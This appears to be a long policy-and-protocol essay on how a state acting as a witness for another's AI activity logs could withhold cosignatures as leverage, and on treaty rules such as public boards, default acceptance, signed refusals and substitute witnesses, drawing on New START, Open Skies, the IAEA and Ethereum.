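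If everyone trusts one relay completely, its statement settles whether the delivery took place. If up to k relays may lie, for either side, k statements are not enough, because the liars could have made them all. But k + 1 statements prove the delivery, because at least one comes from an honest relay. The liars could also stay silent about a real delivery, so there must be k + 1 honest relays in addition to the k liars, or 2k + 1 relays in total.

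Suppose there are two relays, one of which may lie. If C requires statements from both, a relay that favours B can block the proof by staying silent. If C accepts one statement, a relay that favours A can invent a delivery. With three relays and a requirement of two statements, the two honest relays can certify a real delivery, and the liar cannot certify a false one alone.

If two relays may lie, the states need five relays, and C must require statements from three of them. With only four relays, the two liars could stay silent and leave C with two honest statements. C could not accept two as enough, because the two liars could then invent deliveries. The relays must also be independent of one another, since a government that controlled all five could make them all lie.

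This arithmetic assumes that an honest relay knows whether it has delivered the request. If B's server can discard the relay's message and deny receiving it, the relay is in the same position as A was. It can truthfully state that it sent the request twenty times and got no reply, but that shows B is at fault only if the connection between them was working. To certify delivery, the relay needs to leave the request where B cannot deny that it was available, such as in a mailbox that the relay runs on its own territory and B has agreed to check.

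### A public board and a duty to answer

If everyone can read the mailbox, C no longer has to rely on a relay's statement about what was in it. An agreement could set up a public board and require each witness to answer whatever log owners post there. It might work as follows:

1. A sends its request directly to B's witness, as usual. If it has no cosignature after an hour, it posts the complete request on the board, which records the time.
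2. B has 24 hours to post an answer. This must be either a cosignature or a signed refusal that names the check that failed.
3. Anyone can repeat the checks. If B says that the old size is wrong, for example, it must attach the last checkpoint that it cosigned.

C can now tell whether B ignored A's request or A never sent one. The board shows a valid request with no answer in the first case and no request in the second, where A has no grounds for complaint. A false refusal exposes B, because others can see that the checks pass. B also posts its cosignature itself, so A cannot hide it.

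The duty to answer is essential. *Appending Data to Blockchain is not Sufficient for Non-repudiation of Receipt* challenges the common assumption that nobody can deny receiving data posted on a public blockchain. The recipient can still plausibly claim never to have read it. Under a duty to answer, that claim may well be true but is no excuse, because C only needs to know whether B answered in time. C still can't tell from an unanswered request whether an official ordered the silence or a server broke down, and the difference may affect what the agreement does about a missed deadline.

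A must post the whole request. If it posted only a hash, the original dispute would return, with A saying it had sent B the request privately and B denying it. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for blockchains that use a public timestamping service such as Bitcoin. When half or more of a blockchain's participants may be dishonest, the service cannot settle who caused a stall unless the participants post essentially all their data to it.

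That is impractical for a busy blockchain but easy for a witness request, because the proof in a request is about 2 kilobytes at most and the log entries stay with A. The main drawback is that everyone would see the size of A's log, which otherwise might be visible only to the witnesses and A's chosen recipients.

PeerReview starts with a similar system, a simplified one called FullReview, in which every message passes through a trusted entity that shows all computers the same messages in the same order. It then replaces the trusted entity with logs and auditors, partly because it considers that assumption unrealistic and partly because the work grows at least with the square of the number of computers. The assumption is easier to satisfy in a treaty. Twenty logs with hourly checkpoints would produce at most 480 requests a day for each witness, and only the disputed ones would go on the board.

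The states would have to trust the board only partly. It cannot forge a checkpoint from A or an answer from B, because it has neither state's key. But it could reject A's request, or reject B's answer and make B look silent. It could show different countries different versions, which is the problem witnesses exist to prevent. It could also record the wrong time, which matters because only the board can show whether B answered on time. B's cosignature has its own timestamp, but B could backdate it.

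The states could reduce this risk by using several boards, and the arithmetic is the same as for relays. If up to k boards may be dishonest, A posts its request on 2k + 1 boards, and B's deadline starts once k + 1 of them show it. At least one of those k + 1 is honest, so B can find the request by reading every board. B also posts its answer on every board, and the answer counts as on time if k + 1 boards record it before the deadline. A single surviving copy proves what B answered, because B signed it.

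A might try to bury a real request under thousands of useless ones, so the rules should limit each log to one post per scheduled checkpoint. B might claim that it could not reach the boards. Other countries can confirm that the boards were online, but not that B's own connection was working. A long deadline and a second route to the boards both weaken this excuse. A request fits on a few printed sheets, so B's embassy in a country that hosts a board could collect it there and return the answer by hand.

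## Why a state would withhold signatures as pressure

Suppose B's silence on 2 April was deliberate. B's witness received A's checkpoint, but B's government had ordered it not to sign until A relaxed its export controls on chipmaking machines. A's log still contains every entry, and B still has A's signed checkpoint. If B starts signing again on 23 April, one consistency proof between its last signed checkpoint and the new one will show that every entry B cosigned before the gap is still there.

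A immediately loses precision about dates. After three weeks without a signature from B, the next cosignature shows only that the entries added since 2 April existed by 23 April, so A could have written its account of 5 April as late as the 23rd. That inconvenience is hardly enough to change A's trade policy. Any further harm depends on the agreement's rules for checkpoints that B has not signed.

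| If an unsigned checkpoint counts as | A loses |
|---|---|
| filed anyway | B's receipt and precise dates |
| missing | credit for the period, so that A's chip-hours may count as unexplained |
| a breach by A | whatever the agreement takes from violators, such as access to imported chips |

B's leverage over A depends mostly on how the agreement treats checkpoints that B hasn't signed, and only slightly on the cryptography. If those checkpoints count as filed, B has almost no leverage, but if they count as A's breach, B can put A in violation by switching off a server.

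### What B might want

B could have several aims, and it need not announce any of them:

- **A concession on another issue.** B offers to sign again once A lifts its export controls or stops arming one of B's enemies.
- **Doubt about A's compliance.** B says that it could not sign, and leaves the press to guess why. Real uncertainty helps here. Daley recalls how opponents of a nuclear test ban used cavity decoupling, a way to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but they assumed the conditions that would make it easiest and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying.
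- **A pretext for leaving.** B creates a gap in A's record, then cites the gap as A's violation.
- **Retaliation.** A has censured B in some international body, and B wants to impose a cost that stops short of leaving.
- **Delay in a crisis.** A logs that it has shut down certain military AI agents and wants the world to believe it by evening. B takes the full time allowed to sign.

Each of these aims is easier to pursue when outsiders cannot prove who caused the gap.

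### What B gives up

At first, B loses no information by withholding signatures, because A keeps sending its checkpoints. But A can stop. B would then lose its current view of A's log. A could take its time writing its account of those weeks and blame B for the missing dates, so withholding would help A if it really is hiding a training run.

A can also stop signing B's checkpoints, which hurts B if B has to file cosigned checkpoints too. If B withholds its signature over a trade dispute, other governments will see that it may do so again, which gives them a reason to rewrite the agreement so that it no longer needs B as a witness. Repeated withholding is therefore likely to weaken B's leverage.

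### A repeated game of mutual signing

Economists often use a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice in every period, to weigh a gain today against losses later. The version here is an illustration with arbitrary numbers, and nobody has measured them for a real agreement.

In each period A and B decide whether to sign each other's checkpoints. If B withholds while A still signs, B makes a one-off gain, G. From the next period on, neither signs, and each is worse off by L per period than if both had continued. B cares less about later periods than about the present, so it multiplies a loss one period away by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, a loss two periods away by δ², and so on. The later losses add up to:

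```
δL + δ²L + δ³L + ... = δL / (1 − δ)
```

B keeps signing if G, its gain from withholding, is no larger than its total later losses, which requires δ to be at least G / (G + L). With G = 3 and L = 1, that threshold is 0.75. At δ = 0.9 the later losses total 9, so B signs. At δ = 0.5 they total only 1, so B withholds.

A period here is the time A takes to notice and respond, which may be much longer than the interval between checkpoints. If A responds within a day instead of a quarter, B has less time to profit and its losses begin sooner, so G falls and δ rises. Quick detection therefore helps keep both sides signing, even when it doesn't reveal the motive for withholding a signature.

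The formula also assumes that A never signs again, a harsh response that is not very believable because A suffers too. A could instead stop signing for a fixed number of periods. With G = 3, L = 1 and δ = 0.9, three periods of retaliation reduce B's payoff by about 2.4, too little to deter it, while four reduce it by about 3.1, just enough. This milder response also does less damage if the first signature went missing by accident.

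### Who needs the signatures more

So far both states lose the same amount when signing stops. Suppose instead that A loses 4 per period, because foreign chip suppliers will sell to it only while its checkpoints are in order, and B loses 1. Together they lose 5 per period in a standoff. If they end it on terms that leave each better off by 2.5, A has to make concessions to B worth 1.5 per period. A then avoids a loss of 4 but gives up 1.5, while B avoids a loss of 1 and receives 1.5. If both had been losing 4, equal gains would require no concession. Reciprocity therefore protects A only if B needs A's signatures about as much as A needs B's.

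A race in AI can also lower δ. If B believes that the next few months will decide who leads, it has little reason to care about losses after that. Suppose B sees a chance each month that one side will pull so far ahead that the agreement stops mattering. Ignoring any other impatience, δ is one minus that chance. If B expects this to take about two years, the monthly chance is around 1 in 24 and δ is 0.96, above the 0.75 in the example. If B expects it to take about three months, the chance is 1 in 3, δ is 0.67, and B withholds. A state that leads now but expects to lose its lead soon may also prefer to press its demands while it can.

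This fits Daley's view that mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure a lead will last. He argues that the leading state has no incentive to take part if a large lead gives it a lasting and decisive advantage.

A fixed expiry date creates a similar difficulty. In the last period before the agreement ends, neither state has anything to lose by withholding. Both can foresee this, so the threat to stop signing has no force in the period before that either, and in this simple model the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Real governments rarely behave so mechanically, but the threat weakens as the end approaches.

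### New START and matching retaliation

The best-documented case of two rivals withholding verification from each other is New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Verification ran steadily for years. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in a journal of international law.

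The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States announced a new inspection in August 2022, Russia responded within a day by exempting all its facilities from inspection. It said that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out, which the United States denied. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission four days before it was due to start and blamed the state of relations. On 21 February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and a week later Russia stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required. It promised to stay within the treaty's weapons limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches.

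The Russian Foreign Ministry said the same day that the suspension could be reversed if Washington showed political will and made good-faith efforts towards "general de-escalation" (Interfax, *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*). Putin also wanted a clear idea of how future talks would take British and French nuclear weapons into account, according to Bugos (2023) in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. She quotes the analyst Heather Williams, who thought Russia had probably tried, without success, to use the treaty as leverage against American support for Ukraine. But pressure may not have been the only motive. Russia also complained that the United States was asking to inspect bases that Ukraine had tried to strike with American help.

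The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes how the United States responded in steps. On 30 March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its twice-yearly data, the United States withheld its own. From 1 June it also withheld notifications about missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and declined to provide telemetry, the flight data from missile tests. It told Russia about the measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. This was much closer to the mild response in the model than to a permanent stop.

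The pressure did not work. On 2 June an American official said that Moscow had refused to change course (Arms Control Today, *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*). Russia did not get what it wanted on Ukraine either, at least while the Biden administration was in office. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, before the United States had replied to Russia's offer to keep observing the limits informally (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). When the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

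One reason for Russia's failure may be that the United States could manage without the data. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and might have exceeded it by a small number. But the department had high confidence that there had been no large-scale violation, and it did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American security. In the model, this means the American L was small. Russia's may have been larger, since PISM, a Polish research institute, judged in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023) that an arms race would cost Russia more. Another explanation is that Washington cared far more about Ukraine than about inspections.

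The case is politically similar to a withheld cosignature because Russia stayed in the treaty, called its step reversible, and tied it to a quarrel outside the treaty. But Russia withheld information about its own weapons, which is more like a log owner that stops issuing checkpoints. A witness that refuses to sign withholds only its confirmation of another state's record, and the record remains available. In May 2023 the United States published its weapons totals while still withholding the detailed data from Russia. A could similarly publish its unsigned checkpoints.

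Both governments also kept notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. States negotiating an AI agreement could likewise put emergency warnings in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over cosignatures would not interrupt them.

### Open Skies and the power of a single refusal

The Treaty on Open Skies allowed its members, 34 at the time, to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In 2018, experts from 23 countries gathered near Moscow to certify a Russian Tu-214 aircraft, whose camera the members had already approved for two other Russian aircraft. Certification had to be unanimous. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reported that on 11 September the American delegation alone declined to sign and gave no explanation. A week later, an American official told senators that the government had needed to consult more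 technical experts. The next day the United States said it would sign, and it did so on 24 September.

It is unclear whether this was pressure. Washington made no public demand, and *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer 2018) noted in November that the reasons for the delay were still not public. The refusal also did Russia little harm, because no treaty flights took place that year anyway. As a precedent, it mainly shows how easily a state can attribute a missing signature to a need for further technical review. B would find that excuse harder to use, because a witness's checks are simple arithmetic that anyone can repeat, while certifying an aircraft takes judgement about a complicated machine.

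The flights were missing because one small country, Georgia, blocked them over a separate dispute with Russia. Every autumn the treaty's members divided up the next year's flights by consensus. In October 2017 Russia asked for a flight over Georgia, and Georgia blocked the entire package. The dispute went back to 2008, when Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. In 2010 Russia rejected a flight plan near its border with Abkhazia, arguing that the treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of a non-member's border. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing any flight over its territory that Russia took part in. According to Agenda.ge's *Russia makes temporary concessions to Georgia in OSCE aerial surveillance programme* (2018), Georgia would let Russia fly only if the issue of the occupied territories came off the agenda.

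About a hundred flights took place in 2017, but none took place under the quotas in 2018. On 22 October 2018 Russia dropped its request, and the members agreed on flights for 2019. Agenda.ge, a Georgian outlet, credited the resumption to international support for Georgia and expected Russia to try again later, while a Russian statement carried by the Georgian broadcaster Rustavi 2 credited it entirely to Russia's responsible approach.

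Georgia, a far weaker state than Russia, thus got at least a temporary concession, largely because the treaty required consensus. Its refusal grounded flights that mattered to Russia and to many countries with no part in the dispute. Reif quotes Bob Corker, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, as saying that the United States could live without the data but that the freeze hurt the 32 other countries, which had fewer alternatives. The members depended on the flights unequally, and those without reconnaissance satellites lost most. An acceptance rule that required every witness's signature would give each witness the same power over A that Georgia had over the treaty.

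Such a rule would also let states withhold signatures over disputes unrelated to the log. Spitzer describes how the Open Skies commission could not make any decisions from January 2011 to July 2012 because Greece and Turkey disagreed about whether to mention Cyprus's membership application on the agenda.

The comparison has limits, because Georgia was protecting its own airspace and had to approve a plan for future flights, whereas a witness signs a record that already exists. Members could also still arrange voluntary flights over one another without consensus, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* explains, and the United States flew over Ukraine in December 2018. In an AI agreement, a state that wanted its checkpoints witnessed could likewise ask other governments to sign them, even if B withheld its signature.

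The contrast between Georgia's success and Russia's failure over New START is weak evidence, since it rests on two cases that differ in many ways. Public cases may also understate how often pressure works. If A gave in privately as soon as B threatened to stop signing, there might be no visible gap in the signatures.

### Iran and gaps that cannot be repaired

Iran has limited monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, several times and for different stated reasons. In February 2021 it stopped handing over footage from some of the agency's cameras. According to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, this was retaliation for the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, reportedly by Israel. Under a compromise, the cameras kept running and Iran stored the recordings under seal. It would release them if the United States lifted its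 economic sanctions as part of a return to the 2015 nuclear deal.

In June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran, by 30 votes to 2 with 3 abstentions, for failing to explain uranium traces at three undeclared sites. Iran had the agency's 27 extra cameras removed but left about 40 that a separate safeguards agreement required. In a report to its board, *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), the agency estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras came back within three to four weeks and the stored recordings stayed under seal. After a longer gap it would need much stricter measures.

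That deadline is the main difference from a withheld cosignature. Nobody can recover what a camera missed while it was off, but a log keeps recording while the witness withholds its signature. One valid proof then connects the old signature to the new checkpoint, whether the gap lasted three weeks or three years. The uncertainty about dates does grow with time. An AI agreement might still limit gaps to a few weeks, because a longer gap gives an owner with no witness more time to invent a consistent story.

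The sealed recordings suggest a more precise form of pressure. B's witness could keep signing A's checkpoints every hour while B withheld the cosignatures, offering to release them all once A made a concession. A would then recover its precise dates, as long as it trusted B's timestamps. This would be more useful to B than plain silence, because B would have something to offer in return for the concession, and A could concede late without losing anything permanently. But after releasing the cosignatures, B could no longer claim that the checkpoints had never arrived.

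In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, acknowledged that the safeguards agreement permitted this, but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran called the withdrawal retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The agency's board took no action at its November meeting, Arms Control Today's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* reported.

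The right to refuse individual inspectors has legitimate uses, such as keeping out spies. A right to decline individual signatures would too, for instance while a state repairs a compromised witness. The case suggests that a state can also use such a right to apply pressure and face little beyond criticism. An agreement would have to say when a witness may decline to sign, because otherwise B could withhold every signature without breaking a rule.

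After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* reported that 221 of the 223 members present voted in favour. The president signed the law in July. Iranian state television said the suspension would last until certain conditions were met, including guaranteed security for nuclear facilities and scientists, according to DW.

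More than a year later, the agency still had no access to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board meeting on 19 November 2026. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Neither side disputed that the monitoring had stopped, but they disagreed about who was responsible.

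Iran's case for resisting monitoring went beyond leverage. It told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reported. A state that fears another attack may see inspectors as a danger. A witness state has a much weaker claim of this sort, because signing a rival's checkpoint reveals nothing about its own facilities. It could object that its server was exposed to hacking, but using an isolated machine would remove most of that risk. The state that owns the log has a stronger claim, because the log can reveal a good deal about its activity.

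### The North Korea panel and the removal of a witness

In the cases so far, states held back data, access or consent but left the monitoring body in place. In 2024 Russia went further and ended one by blocking the renewal of its mandate. Since 2009 a panel of experts had reported to the UN Security Council on violations of the sanctions against North Korea, and the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March thirteen of the fifteen members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The mandate ended on 30 April.

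Russia had wanted the Council to put an expiry date on the sanctions themselves, so the veto may have been an attempt to win that concession. But the panel had also been investigating reports that North Korea was sending arms to Russia, which gave Russia a reason to end the panel's work whatever happened to the sanctions.

The nearest equivalent for activity logs would be a state blocking renewal of the agreed list of witnesses. This would do far more damage than withholding one signature, because it would affect every log at once and need no further action by that state. It would also be public. Russia could not have blamed its veto on a lost message, because everyone knows who cast it.

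In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Russia and China are not members, and the team reports without a UN mandate. Witnesses that lost their place in an AI agreement could similarly keep signing, since a cosignature is mathematically valid with or without a treaty. Each government would then have to decide whether to rely on their signatures.

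## What should happen when a signature is missing

An agreement needs a rule for checkpoints that B has not signed. It could exclude them or count them after a deadline. It could also require B to explain why it hasn't signed, let another witness sign in B's place, or reduce the weight of B's signature while B stays silent. No treaty has applied any of these rules to cosignatures, so the comparison below is an inference from how witnesses work. It assumes that A needs only B's signature.

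| Rule | B's server fails for three days | B withholds its signature over export controls | A's checkpoint contradicts one that B signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsigned checkpoint does not count | A loses three days of credit through no fault of its own | B can block A's filings for as long as it likes | The false checkpoint stays out |
| It counts after a deadline unless B objects | A's filings go through | B must object openly or lose its leverage | The false checkpoint stays out only if B objects in time |
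| B may refuse only with a signed reason from a closed list | The rule has no effect, because B can send nothing | B must give a reason that others can show to be false, or stay silent | B gives the true reason and attaches the evidence |
| A substitute may sign | A's filings go through | B loses most of its leverage | A may find a substitute that never saw the earlier checkpoint |
| A silent witness loses weight | B loses little if the outage is short | B's influence falls week by week | B loses weight for doing its job, if a refusal counts as silence |

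Refusing to count unsigned checkpoints protects best against a forked log, but it gives B the kind of veto that Georgia had over Open Skies flights. The other rules weaken that veto, but without further safeguards they can help A file a false checkpoint or punish B for an honest refusal.

### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Arms control negotiators faced a similar choice when they had to decide whether an inspection that one state demands and another opposes should go ahead if the other members cannot agree.

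Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which governs these inspections, gives the convention's Executive Council 12 hours to stop one. To do so, three quarters of all Council members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision, and the deliberations must not delay the inspectors. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost.

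The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), by contrast, allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request.

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member chemical weapons council, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members abstain or stay away. On the test-ban council, 22 members can prevent an inspection by abstaining or staying away.

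The test-ban treaty requires approval to start an inspection but not to continue one. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all the members, at least 26, votes within 72 hours to end it. A cosigning agreement could work the same way. B would have to expressly sign the opening checkpoint of A's log, which has no history to check, but later checkpoints would count unless B objected.

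These precedents show what governments agreed to in writing, but not how well either default works. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The risks also differ, because an unjustified inspection may expose a state's secrets, whereas wrongly accepting a checkpoint puts a false record on file.

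### Counting a checkpoint when B is silent

For routine checkpoints, the chemical weapons default is the better model. If A's checkpoint counts after 24 hours unless B objects, B gains little by staying silent. But A could abuse a simple version of this rule by signing two conflicting checkpoints, showing one to C and the other to a fourth country, and waiting a day for both to count. The default should therefore apply only to checkpoints that A has posted on the public board, and A should be limited to one post for each scheduled time.

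A could also submit a false checkpoint while B's server was down, or even cause the outage. Checkpoints filed by default should therefore be provisional. When B's witness comes back online, it checks each checkpoint A posted in the meantime against the one before. Three days of hourly checkpoints need 72 proofs, which a computer can check almost instantly. If they all pass, B signs the latest checkpoint and the whole series becomes final. If one fails, the checkpoints from that point on no longer count.

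The agreement would also have to specify what A may do with a provisional checkpoint. If A can use one to import chips, B's objection may come too late. If A has to wait for final status, B can delay the chips by withholding its signature and so regain its leverage. One compromise is a time limit. A checkpoint could become final without B's signature after 30 days, for example, and B could still present a fork as evidence of a violation.

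The public record should mark a checkpoint that became final in this way as "filed without B's signature", so that relying parties can identify it. C can conclude from B's cosignature that B saw this version of the log, but can't conclude anything about what B saw from the passing of a deadline.

### What B must produce when it refuses

An agreement cannot oblige B to sign everything A submits. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* forbids a witness from cosigning a checkpoint if the consistency proof fails. Under an absolute duty to sign, B would have to cosign it anyway, even when that meant signing both sides of a fork, and C could learn nothing from B's signature. B must also be free to stop signing if someone steals its key.

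The duty to answer on the public board avoids this problem, because B can meet it with a signed refusal. The protocol provides only unsigned error codes, so an agreement would have to add signed refusals and list the acceptable reasons. A workable list might look like this:

| B's reason | What B must attach | How A can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints have the same size but different roots | Both checkpoints, with A's signatures | Explain how both came to exist |
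| The new checkpoint does not extend the old one | The last checkpoint B cosigned and the new one | Publish a proof that connects them |
| A gave the wrong old size | The last checkpoint B cosigned | Submit the request again with the correct size |
| A's signature is invalid | The checkpoint as B received it | Sign the checkpoint again |
| B has lost control of its key | A notice signed with a backup key, with a date for resuming | Use a substitute witness until then |

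When B says that a checkpoint does not extend the old one, A should have to prove that it does. A signs the checkpoint but not the consistency proof sent with it, so if A sent the request privately, a bad proof would not show which state is at fault, because B could have altered a good one. B should therefore publish the two signed checkpoints, and A should have a day to publish a proof connecting them. A can easily produce this proof if its log has only grown, but not if it has rewritten earlier entries.

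The list should leave out "unknown log", even though it is a valid error in the protocol. A witness recognises only the logs its operator has configured, so B could make that answer true by removing A's log from its witness's configuration. The list should also leave out "further technical review", the explanation American officials gave for their delay over the Russian aircraft.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses a closed list, but its members may disagree about what counts as frivolous. Most of the reasons in the table can be checked by calculation. The exception is a lost key, which nobody outside B can confirm, so B could use it as an excuse for a political refusal. Limiting this reason to two weeks and having a substitute ready would make the excuse less useful.

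False refusals also need a penalty. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* penalizes frivolous or abusive inspection requests. Its Executive Council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, and can suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the Council. Similarly, a state that signed a false refusal could pay the costs of the dispute and lose its place as a witness for a year. A state that repeatedly missed the deadline could face a milder penalty, since its silence may have an innocent cause.

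### Choosing a substitute witness

If a monitoring station breaks down, the test-ban treaty allows temporary arrangements to cover the gap, provided the Executive Council approves them and the states directly affected agree. They last up to a year, and the members can renew them for another.

A cosigning agreement could adopt a similar rule, but the choice of substitute matters more than it does for a seismic station. C trusts B's signature because B is A's rival, and a signature from A's ally would not give C the same assurance. B should therefore name its own substitute, such as E, a state friendly to B, when it joins the agreement. If the rule required B's consent during a dispute, B could withhold its own signature and block the substitute too.

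E also has to start from the last checkpoint B cosigned. Suppose B has signed A's log at 5,000 entries and again at 5,400, but E last saw it at 5,000. B's server then fails, and A rewrites the last 400 entries. If E checks the new checkpoint only against its own record, the first 5,000 entries match and E signs, whereas a consistency proof from B's checkpoint at 5,400 would fail. B should therefore publish every checkpoint it cosigns, and E should follow the log continuously.

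A must not be able to replace B with E just because B has caught A in a contradiction. If B has filed a signed refusal with evidence of a fork, the agreement should bar any substitute from signing until A has answered the refusal.

### Ethereum's inactivity leak

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, stops finalizing new blocks if validators with more than a third of the total voting weight go offline. Validators vote on blocks, and larger deposits give their votes more weight. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the total weight have voted for it.

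When this lasts for more than a few rounds of voting, the "inactivity leak" begins. The software gradually takes away the deposits of validators that are not voting, and the losses speed up the longer they stay away. As those deposits shrink, the active validators' share of the total grows until it reaches two thirds and blocks can become final again. Lewis-Pye and colleagues describe such leaks as heuristics for holding participants accountable. The leak does not establish why a validator is silent, so a validator with a broken cable loses its deposit in the same way as a saboteur.

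Suppose an AI agreement copies this rule for nine witnesses with one vote each, and a checkpoint needs two thirds of the total weight. If four rivals of A stop signing, the remaining five votes out of nine are 56%, which is not enough. If a witness that doesn't sign loses half its weight each week, the four rivals together have two votes left after one week. The other five witnesses then hold five votes out of seven, or 71%, and can accept A's checkpoints without the four rivals' signatures.

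This is useful if the rivals are withholding their signatures for political reasons. But A could get the same result by attacking the rivals' network connections. Without a public board, A would not need an attack, because it could stop sending the rivals checkpoints and claim that they had stopped answering.

The leak can even help A get a fork accepted. Suppose A cuts the four rivals off from the other five witnesses, but keeps sending each group checkpoints from a different branch of its log. Each group sees the other as silent. The group of five can accept its branch after one week, as before. The group of four has only 62% of the weight after one week, but 76% after two. Both branches then satisfy the acceptance rule, although no witness has signed both. Ethereum faces the same danger if its network splits for long enough.

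Governments would probably telephone each other to compare what they had seen well before two weeks had passed. Still, an agreement should require the weights to be calculated once, from the answers on the public board, rather than by each group from what it sees. A signed refusal should count as an answer. Otherwise A could lower B's weight by deliberately submitting inconsistent checkpoints for B to reject.

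Transferring B's vote to its reserve, E, until B has caught up would be safer still. A would then gain little by cutting off B, because a state of B's choosing would still hold the vote. An agreement with such reserves has little need for a leak.

### Witnesses that sign automatically

B would have less room to withhold a signature for political reasons if a sealed device did the signing. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) concerns witnesses protected by confidential computing, in which a processor shields a program and its data even from the machine's operator. A and B could examine the witness program together before the device created its key. The device would then sign every valid checkpoint it received, and if the protection held, B's officials could not make it skip one.

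B would still control the device's surroundings, and could interfere in several ways:

- It could switch off the power or disconnect the network.
- It could discard A's requests on their way to the device. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* allows an operator to place a relay server, called a bastion, between the witness and the internet, and such a server could act as a filter.
- It could delete A from the device's list of logs, or replace the public key listed for A. The device would then reject A's checkpoints while following its program correctly.
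- It could restore an old copy of the device's storage. The device would forget the latest checkpoint it had signed, and might sign a conflicting one.

Technical measures can make most of this harder. If A encrypts its requests so that only the device can read them, a filter cannot easily distinguish A's requests from anyone else's. A counter that only goes up can reveal that someone has restored old storage. The device could also require signatures from both A and B before changing its list of logs. The test-ban treaty divides control in a comparable way, since states own and operate the monitoring stations they host but the treaty's technical secretariat has authority over the network.

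None of these measures prevents B from switching the device off, but the states can make doing so more damaging to B. If the same device witnesses every log in the agreement, B cannot switch it off without also withholding signatures from friendly states. If the device signs other states' checkpoints for hours while A's request remains unsigned on the board, B cannot blame a general failure. The states could also put the device in a third country, though B would then have to trust the host not to interfere.

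### When international law allows a state to stop signing

If the agreement imposes no duty to sign, B needs no legal excuse to stop. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. If there is a duty, B might still be able to suspend it as a countermeasure, a breach that the law excuses because it responds to another state's breach. The International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001) sets out the conditions. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and although its articles are not a treaty, courts and governments often treat them as a guide to existing law.

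A countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrongful act, and its purpose must be to make the offender comply, not to punish it. This is a serious obstacle for B, which stopped signing on 2 April because of A's export controls. If A was legally free to impose the controls, there was no wrongful act, and B's refusal is itself a breach. An honest mistake about A's conduct would not excuse B.

If the controls do break a promise to B, B does not have to respond in the same field. In principle it could withhold signatures over a trade violation, although a response in a related field is more likely to be proportionate. But the Commission notes that members of the World Trade Organization must use its dispute procedure to seek redress for violations of its agreements. If A has broken one of those agreements, B should take its complaint there.

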